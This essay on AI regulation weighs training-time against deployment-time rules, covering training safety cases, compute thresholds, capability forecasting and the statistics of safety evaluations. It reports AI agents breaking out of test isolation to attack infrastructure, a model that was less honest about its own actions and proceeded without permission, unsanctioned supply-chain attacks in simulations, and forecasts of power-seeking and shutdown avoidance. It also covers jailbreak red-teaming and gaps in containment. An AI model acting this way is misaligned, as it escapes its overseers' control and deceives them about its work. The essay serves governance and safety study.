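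This evidence supports step 1 fairly well. OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software of the public version of ChatGPT, and found that they could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic similarly says that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what happened. The same model may therefore be more dangerous in a laboratory than when customers use it. Context made a large difference, but the developer could have known what the context was.

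The point applies less well to METR's other two dangers, theft of a model's weights and misuse by employees. A company can assess how well it protects the weights, but it knows no more about what a thief would do with them than about what a customer would. It can also limit which employees have access to a model without knowing all their motives. Step 2 is partly right in both cases, but security and access rules can still reduce the danger.

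### Safety cases for a training run

Rules for this stage need a way to decide whether a training run is safe enough to continue. One candidate is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for extending the idea to training by requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

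A safety case for release has to deal with people and settings outside the developer's control, including users who try to get around the safeguards. A case for a training run only has to show that the model will not do serious harm while the company trains it in an environment the company built, not that anyone could safely use the result. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover neither internal nor external deployment.

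The model is also more or less finished at release, but it keeps changing during training, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says it may not have completed its safety training. Evidence of good behaviour in the first week of a run may be out of date by the third week. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) therefore describes relying mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own alignment (its tendency to act as people intend) and on controls in the wider system once the model has broader access. The company requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to outside users.

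Under the guidelines, developers should look for faulty training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether a model recognises when someone is testing it. They should also attack their own isolation measures, using versions of the model saved partway through the run, to find gaps before the model does. A live monitoring system should pause the run automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert. In the review, as 卜 describes it in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another member of the team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and any senior reviewer can veto the run. If someone later discovers a flaw that could invalidate the argument, the company should be ready to pause every affected run.

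A decision from the same month shows how the case for releasing a model can differ from the case for training it further. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that the model was less honest about its own actions than its predecessor and more inclined to go ahead without permission. But the company hoped to continue reinforcement learning from the same base model. These positions are consistent if the training environment can contain such behaviour. A model that behaves well enough with customers might also not qualify for further training in a laboratory with poor isolation and no monitoring.

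OpenAI wrote these guidelines itself, and its managers hold the vetoes. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with its legal duties, covers internal deployment only in some cases. In November the company brought in four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to examine models during training and internal use. Apollo will investigate whether training has encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of assessors but objects that they get less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable.

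### Contain the model or forbid the training?

Someone who prefers rules on use can accept most of this and still blame the test environments. Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake, and the September incident also involved a misconfiguration. They could then propose a containment rule that requires developers to isolate models properly, check their contractors' work and monitor what happens, without restricting which models a company may train. Anthropic leans towards this view of its own incidents, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around a model). It thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet.

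This reply is largely right about Anthropic's cases and the September one. It fits the July attack less well, because OpenAI had tested the isolation that its agents broke through. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security. Some agents with the same opportunity also refused to take part, so the environment alone did not determine what happened.

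Containment rules also have to sort models, since the isolation a model needs depends on what it can do. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and applies its strictest controls to Astra and other cybersecurity work. This sorts models by capability before release, without judging whether they will benefit their eventual users. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models, and says that its new security standards have caused significant costs and delays.

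A strict containment rule stops a training run if the developer cannot show that its containment is good enough. This is a realistic possibility, given the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood found in October, after OpenAI had already tightened its controls. By the start of December, OpenAI was proposing that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability threshold. InfoCom reports that OpenAI left open who would enforce this and what part governments might play. A run stopped under such a rule could resume once the safeguards were ready.

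## What can be known while a model is being trained

Step 2 of the argument is stronger for harm after release than for harm inside the developer's laboratory, because during training nobody knows who will use the model or for what. The developer does know how much computation it plans to use, what data it has gathered and what it wants the model for. It can also use these plans and the results of smaller models to forecast the finished model's capabilities. A regulator could use any of these signals to decide which training runs need attention, but most of the signals concern what the model can do rather than how it will be used.

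### Estimating training compute

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token in the training data, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, nearly all of them weights. This gives a simple estimate:

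training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues use this approximation in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They note that it omits the computation used to relate tokens to one another, which is negligible when the network is wide enough relative to the length of the passages it reads.

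Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A model with 400 billion parameters would need 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the same data. Some legal duties are set to begin above a certain amount of training compute, such as 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act or 10^26 in SB 1047 and a 2023 US executive order. The smaller model is below both thresholds, and the larger one is between them. With 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches 10^25 at about 110 billion parameters and 10^26 at about 1.1 trillion. The smaller model would also pass 10^25 if the company trained it on 24 trillion tokens.

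Someone who knows only the hardware can make a similar estimate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its full theoretical speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Training the smaller model in a week would therefore take at least 33,000 of these chips, and the larger one about 190,000. The real numbers would be higher, because chips rarely run at full speed.

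The estimate is less clear for some designs, such as a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts. If the model with 400 billion parameters used a tenth of them for each token, the formula would give 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP counting all the parameters, which is above the EU threshold, and 3.6 × 10^24 counting only those in use, which is below it. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complains that the policies of the time did not specify which to count. Hooker would count all the experts because the model's performance depends on every one, although the chips perform only the smaller number of operations.

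### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is currently the best way to pick out general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. Their main reason is scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) falls smoothly across many training runs as compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to do better on tests of ability, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or they pursue the wrong goals.

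They concede that some other measures track risk better, but these come too late for a first filter. A capability evaluation requires a trained model, and a count of users requires a released one. A company can estimate compute before training starts, and has good reason to do so carefully when a run costs millions of dollars. The company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the data or the design. Compute is also hard to fake. A developer that uses less compute with the same methods will get a weaker model, but it might lower the model's score on a particular test without weakening it much.

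Compute also roughly indicates who can afford the duties. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated the hardware cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They assumed an optimistically low rental price and left out salaries and earlier experiments. Even at these low estimates, most universities and small companies would have stayed below the thresholds.

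But they call compute only a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. In a simple linear model where each of these correlations is 0.8 (an invented figure) and nothing else connects the four quantities, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. Capability is an imperfect guide to risk because risk also depends on how many attackers there are and how well society can defend itself.

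For this reason, Heim and Koessler would attach only limited duties to a compute threshold. A developer whose model exceeded it would notify the government, evaluate the model and assess its risks. The developer would also take precautions, such as securing the weights, but could relax them if the evaluations showed they were unnecessary. Any further safeguards would depend on the evaluation results rather than on compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also argues that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. SB 1047 mostly followed this pattern by requiring a risk assessment before release.

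### Hooker's case against thresholds

Hooker thinks the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed compute threshold to work. The essay gives examples of small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and beats Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% over about two years. Hooker attributes much of the recent progress to better data and training methods.

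These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because they sort models by size, while the thresholds are set by the number of operations used in training. By the formula above, a model with 8 billion parameters takes as much compute to train as one with 160 billion if its developer uses 20 times as many tokens. Some of the small models may therefore have taken more compute than their size suggests. But methods and data clearly matter too, so two models trained with the same compute can differ a lot in ability.

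Hooker also objects that no policy had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26, and that hardly any models in use in mid-2024 exceeded either. A single threshold affects different kinds of model unequally. For example, each extra language adds to the compute a model needs, so a threshold may penalise developers who serve many languages. And if one of two otherwise identical models is given safety training, it becomes much less risky, but its compute figure hardly changes. This last objection is right about compute, but under Heim and Koessler's scheme both models would go on to an evaluation, which could detect the difference.

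Hooker instead proposes a threshold that changes each year to select roughly the top 5 to 10 percent of models on an index of several measures, including tests for the particular risks that worry the government. This index would probably sort finished models better than compute does. But a developer cannot run those tests before training begins, so a rule that applies at the start of a run would still need a measure available by then. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) says that compute and cost can be poor proxies but may be the only workable ones until government agencies can evaluate AI systems well.

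### How the link is loosening

As training gets cheaper, a regulator that never adjusts its compute threshold could end up with both more false negatives and more false positives. Better methods reduce the operations needed for a given ability, so a larger number of dangerous models could fall below the threshold. Cheaper chips reduce the price of each operation, so more developers can exceed it. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler found only a handful of models above 10^25 operations and none officially reported above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

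In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how much the ability attainable with a fixed amount of compute has changed. They used the results of about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 on six standard tests, or benchmarks. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that only about 2% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute would exceed. They fitted this boundary to older models and checked whether it still held for newer ones.

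On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models within the boundary differed by at most two percentage points from what Zhang and colleagues expected. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the boundary. Post-training made a large difference to scores in mathematics and instruction following, but little difference on tests that depend mainly on knowledge. At 10^24 FLOP, the estimated boundary was 83% for instruction following and 54% for mathematics.

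The study partly supports both sides. Pretraining compute still sets a fairly stable limit on some abilities, but not on mathematical reasoning, where post-training has improved fastest. The study compared older and newer models only at amounts of compute found in both groups, so it tested whether the relationship lasts over time, not whether it extends to larger models. Its benchmarks also measure general skills rather than dangerous ones.

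Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and ability. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student acquires some of the teacher's ability with much less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes distillation as a way for a capable model to stay below a compute threshold, because the student's total doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher. A regulator that asked where the training data came from could still trace the student to its teacher.

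Long phases of reinforcement learning make it less clear which computation a rule should count. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it and, apart from one small robotics model, never more than about 14% in the cases they knew of. That assumption is less reliable now that post-training accounts for more of the gains in capability. If the company in the earlier example spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, the total for its model with 70 billion parameters would rise from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25. The model would then exceed the EU threshold only if reinforcement learning counted. The EU's AI Act suggests including computation that improves a model before deployment, which a company can also estimate in advance.

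Computation at the time of use is a harder problem. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts, so a model below the threshold might match one above it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a threshold that included this computation would depend on both the model and how someone used it. This is good evidence for step 2, since the developer doesn't know during training how much computation a future customer will use on each question.

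According to the same essay, however, these gains will probably level off, and a model as capable as GPT-4 probably could not make good use of 100,000 times the usual computation. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that the chance of solving a programming problem at least once rose predictably with the number of attempts, and that models with more training compute benefited more from extra attempts. If this also holds for larger models, extra attempts will not necessarily let a weaker model catch up with a stronger one that makes just as many.

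Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. For the model with 70 billion parameters, that would be equivalent to training with between 3.2 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above one threshold or both. Larger models can use many of the same improvements, so the ranking of models may change less than their absolute abilities. Compute can therefore still help a regulator find the year's most capable models, but a regulator that uses a compute threshold to tell when a model first becomes dangerous has to keep revising it.

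### Forecasting particular skills

A developer can predict fairly accurately how far the loss will fall during a training run. But a regulator cares about particular skills, which are harder to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues studied this problem by testing five families of models on multiple-choice questions.

A language model gets a multiple-choice question right if it assigns the correct answer a higher probability than any other choice. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 10% and a wrong answer 12%, while a larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer, but it still gets the question wrong. If the wrong answer's probability had risen only to 15%, the larger model would have got the question right. To predict the result, a forecaster also needs to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

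Schaeffer and colleagues studied how closely a model's results on individual school science questions followed its training compute. When they measured the probability the model gave the correct answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they measured that probability relative to the other choices, it was that high for only 40%, and scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The pattern was similar on other benchmarks. So the loss can fall smoothly while scores on particular questions move irregularly.

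In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compared 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of different abilities and found that three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. Within a family, the most important factor rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, but families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability. Using a relationship fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how GPT-4 would perform as an agent, but they also needed GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests. Their method therefore works better for a model that already exists in some form than for a training run that hasn't started, especially if the developer has changed its training methods.

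Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, were more successful. They ran 130 experiments and predicted scores directly from compute, without first predicting the loss. Their formula, where C is training compute and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark, is:

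−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

If each tenfold increase in compute halves the negative logarithm of accuracy, for example, the first increase raises accuracy from 25% to 50%, and the second raises it to about 71%. Scores on multiple-choice tests are first adjusted for lucky guesses.

The Apple researchers fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error across 12 benchmarks was about two percentage points, although it was nearly six for a set of mathematics problems. The results were probably better partly because the researchers kept the design, the data and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly reports that loss reliably corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stays the same. But the largest run in the Apple study used only about 1/250 of the compute of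 a run at the EU threshold.

How far ahead developers can forecast seems to depend on whether they have models of a comparable size. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts on one benchmark were useful when the smaller models used at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. For the run of 3.6 × 10^25, that would require results from models trained with at least 3.6 × 10^23.

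Forecasts can also improve once training has begun. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), a separate neural network predicted a model's future scores from its scores so far and its loss on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard formula. A developer has these scores and losses throughout training, but an outside regulator has them only if a rule requires the developer to share them.

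These results count against the stronger reading of step 2, that nobody can know anything useful before the model is finished. But most of the studies predict scores on ordinary tests, and a small error in a predicted score can correspond to a large error in predicting success on a long task. Suppose an attack requires 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed. A model with a 90% chance of completing each step will complete the whole attack about 12% of the time. At 95% per step it will succeed about 36% of the time, and at 99% about 82%. Someone relying on a forecast that is off by only a few points could therefore misjudge when an attack becomes practical.

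### Biological data and stated purpose

The training data indicates which subjects a model will know about. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set its reporting threshold partly by the type of training data. Its reporting duties normally applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as the amino acid sequences of proteins.

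According to Heim and Koessler, specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, which was a reason to set a lower threshold for them. But Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for such tools at all, because there was little research on how their abilities grow with compute and because data quality matters more. The low cost of training also meant that many developers could exceed the threshold.

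Hooker gives examples of errors in both directions. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the biological threshold by a factor of six but did not appear much riskier than earlier models. Galactica-120B could work with biological sequences but probably did not count as a biological model, because most of its data was not biological.

A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of its data. A run of 5 × 10^25 operations with 40% biological data would use roughly 2 × 10^25 operations on biological sequences, 200 times that threshold, and the developer would still not have to report it. A developer that trained only on biological sequences would have to report a run of slightly more than 10^23 operations. The amount of biological data would have been a better guide than its share, although neither would show what the model had learned.

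A developer's stated purpose differs from other signals because it directly concerns use. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2023) recommends that lawmakers define a rule's scope by techniques, applications or capabilities, and not by the term "AI". It also argues that a legal definition should be precise, include the cases that need regulation and no others, and be easy to apply with the information people normally have. For a narrow product such as a facial recognition system, the intended application may meet these conditions fairly well even during training. For a general-purpose model, the developer may truthfully say only that it is meant to be useful for many things.

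A model built for one specialised task can still be used for good or harm. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A medical researcher could use a model like this to find where a drug might attach to a protein, and a weapons programme could use the same predictions to study toxins. The training data and compute would be identical in both cases. A developer might honestly declare that the model was for medicine, but the declaration wouldn't bind anyone who later obtained a copy.

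Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and Heim and Koessler expect people to use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so a failure could affect more people. But a regulator cannot tell from compute whether an employer will use a model to discriminate against job applicants, and Heim and Koessler would leave that mainly to rules on how models are used. Similarly, an inspector could know during training that a protein model was likely to make accurate predictions about toxins, but not who would ask for them. Knowing what the model could probably do would be enough to justify testing it and securing its weights before anyone decided who should have access.

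## What tests of a finished model can show

After training, the developer can give the model tasks and watch what it does, but still doesn't know who will use it. Step 2 depends on how much a laboratory test reveals about a model's behaviour after release. A model passes a safety test if the testers do not find the dangerous ability or behaviour they are looking for. So a model passes if it attempts a cyberattack but is unable to carry it out.

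### Four kinds of test

A capability test gives the model a task and checks whether it succeeds. Many capability tests are benchmarks, whose fixed questions make it easy to compare models. Others are closer to real work. For example, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has models attack simulated computer networks. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network, but noted that real networks have security features that its simulations lack.

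A propensity test gives the model a choice and records what it does. In September 2026, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Testers can also build a honeypot, a situation in which the model could apparently do harm unnoticed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a honeypot can show that a model is misaligned but not that it is aligned, because the model might behave differently in a situation nobody has tried.

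In red teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and try to make a model misbehave. A red team can change its approach as it learns how the model responds, so it may find failures that a fixed list of questions would miss. But its results are harder to reproduce. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the results can depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they run and which tools the model can use.

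A human uplift trial measures how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers give one group access to the model and a control group only ordinary resources, usually including the internet, then compare the groups' performance. This is the most direct measure of marginal risk. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, describes several problems with such trials. Search engines increasingly include AI, so people in the control group may get AI help without looking for it. They may also use a commercial chatbot after hours or talk to people in the other group. These problems make the groups more alike and can hide a real effect.

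Small trials can also be hard to interpret. Suppose 5 of 20 people with the model complete a task, compared with 2 of 20 without it. If the model made no difference, chance would still put at least five of the seven successful people in the group with the model about one time in five. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out a protocol with volunteers, recommends that such studies describe how AI changes people's work instead of testing for a single yes or no. It argues that regulators do not currently need one unambiguous answer. But a rule like SB 1047, which made release depend on an assessment of risk, would require a decision even if the trial was inconclusive.

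### Successes and failures

A model that completes a task can do it, at least under the conditions of the test, but when a model fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to draw it out. Barnett and Thiergart therefore say that tests set a lower bound on a model's capabilities and cannot set an upper one. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in a benchmark (flaws that let an attacker overwrite part of a program's memory). Other researchers then put the same model in a better harness, and it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

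Test results also depend on how many tokens the testers let a model use. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens per task, and some tasks took up to 50 million. A tester who stopped at a million tokens would have recorded that the models couldn't do any of these tasks. AISI and Irregular jointly found that newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones, so testing them with a budget that was adequate for older models may understate what they can do.

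Some tests are designed to understate what a model can do. When AISI measures how long a task models can handle, it limits the models to 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a maximum task length. Results from the limited tests are useful for comparing models, but a regulator shouldn't treat them as the most a model could do.

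Testers can reduce this problem by giving themselves advantages that attackers lack, such as using a version of the model without safety training or fine-tuning it for the dangerous task. If skilled testers with these advantages still cannot get a model to do something harmful, an amateur with an ordinary account probably can't either. Barnett and Thiergart are less confident that this holds for governments, which may have more resources and expertise than the testers. They also point out that attackers have almost the same advantages as testers if the model's weights are open or stolen.

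An attack reported as successful may also have failed. Riegler and colleagues used five small models to produce 225 attacks each on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, trying to obtain instructions for explosives, phishing and hacking. An AI judge rated 40% of the attacks on Claude as successful, but when a researcher read those answers, none contained usable harmful content. For GPT-4o, the figure fell from 61% to 46%. Only one researcher did this review, and kept no record of the individual decisions. Three automated graders using a published scoring guide also rated GPT-4o as far more harmful than Claude, but they gave Claude a low rate instead of zero.

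It can also be unclear which part of a system is responsible for its success. In another experiment by Riegler and colleagues, a small model found all nine security flaws that they had planted in a program, using handmade components that included a collection of known attacks and a tool that checked whether the program crashed. Without these components, the model produced no crashes and identified the faulty line for only two flaws. The model contributed little to the system's success, so a regulator that restricted access to the model would have missed the more important part of the system.

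### The arithmetic of a clean test

Testers can put a number on how much a run without failures rules out. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of behaving dangerously each time someone uses it. The probability that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time, they solve:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For a large number of trials, the answer is close to:

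*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this a 95% upper confidence bound. If the true rate were above this bound, fewer than one in twenty tests of this size would find no failures.

After 1,000 clean trials, meaning trials with no dangerous response, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous responses is about 0.3%. If people then use the model 10 million times, the test result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 30,000 dangerous responses. Lowering the bound to one in 10 million would take about 30 million clean trials. Whether 1,000 trials are enough depends on the harm. A company might accept 30,000 rude answers, but even one set of working instructions for a biological weapon could be too many.

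The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but they often aren't. Testers tend to write many versions of the same few requests, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If each group contains 25 similar prompts and the correlation between answers in a group is 0.1, 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 294 independent ones. The upper bound then rises to roughly 1%, or 100,000 dangerous responses in 10 million uses.

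### When a clean result is strong evidence

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses similar arithmetic to work out when a clean result should change a regulator's mind. Kaur, who works in industry at APIsec Research Labs, claims no new mathematics. She credits the underlying bound to a 1983 medical paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, so readers can check her figures without relying on her or her employer.

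Her method compares two possibilities: that the model fails at some suspected rate *p*, and that it fails at half that rate. A clean result is more likely if the lower rate is correct. It multiplies the odds of the higher rate by:

((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))^*n*

A test with a few hundred requests gives a regulator much less information about rare failures than about common ones. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 harmful requests. Suppose a regulator thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. If the model refuses all 520 requests, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only to about 44%.

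This table gives the number of independent clean trials that Kaur's method requires.

| Suspected failure rate | To halve the odds | To cut the odds tenfold | To cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The worse an unsafe release would be compared with an unnecessary delay, the further the odds need to fall. A regulator who starts with even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the hundredfold reduction. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined had 2,100 items, which is enough to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 1,000.

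Kaur assumes that a benchmark can feasibly include at most 100,000 trials. If so, a clean result cannot even halve the odds when the suspected rate of harm is below about 1 in 72,000. For harms that rare, she argues, regulators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence.

Kaur's limit is debatable. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million conversations at OpenAI, using an AI model to grade them. With that many independent trials, her limit would move to about 1 in 940,000. Her standard is also demanding, because it requires distinguishing a failure rate from one half as high. Distinguishing it from a rate of zero would take about half as many trials. Neither change would make the method work for a failure that happens once in 100 million uses.

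A clean result from a skilled red team can be much stronger evidence than one from a list of prompts. Suppose, to use Kaur's invented figures, that a team would break 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it tries and fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, the same result cuts the odds by only a third. To estimate how often they would break a dangerous model, testers would have to try their methods on a model they already knew was dangerous. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them. She also warns against counting each message in a red team's campaign as a separate trial, because each one builds on the last.

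### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A test that records only whether the model failed discards useful information. A model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply the next time someone sends the same words. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest ones among many more requests.

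They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

score = −log(−log *p*)

They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed it. They extend the line to make a forecast for rarer requests. Extreme value theory, which statisticians also use to study events such as floods, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

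Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, or 10^−4, and one request in 1,000 has at least 1 in 1,000, or 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the trend continues, it will shrink by another quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold. One request in 10,000 would have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−2.25, or about 1 in 180, and one in 100,000 would have at least 1 in 49. A test of 1,000 requests might well have produced no harmful answer at all.

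A model that rarely gives harmful answers can still be likely to give at least one over many requests. If each of 10,000 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Forecasts with such a wide margin of error can still be useful as early warnings.

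The researchers also tried to predict when a model would seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a medical or sales assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about what it would do. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where none of the instructions in the small test had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad option. A model may also act differently when doing real work than its quiz answers suggest.

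The method has other limits. In most of the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, because finding the probability of any harmful answer requires many samples. They checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many requests as the small test contained, but a popular model may receive billions. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, so they didn't study attackers who learn from their failures or users who find new purposes for a model.

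The forecasts can go wrong even without such changes. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used the method to forecast the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word when given messages from real users that had been marked as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast for 2,050 messages, made from 250 others, was too low by a factor of about 60. A forecast can fail like this when a rare kind of message triggers much worse behaviour than common ones do. If only one message in 100 million is of this kind, a test with a million messages will probably contain none, while a service that handles ten billion will receive about 100.

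Another approach is to make rare failures more common during the test, then correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this with deliberately unsafe versions of a model, which produce harmful answers more often. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that provoking many severe failures may itself be dangerous. They instead trained models to fail in ways that are easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. Nobody has yet checked any of these methods against a catastrophic failure in real use, since that would require one to happen.

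### How tests differ from real use

All of these calculations apply to requests like the ones in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks with about 9,000 messages from real users and found that benchmark prompts were roughly three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, though they weren't meant to. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

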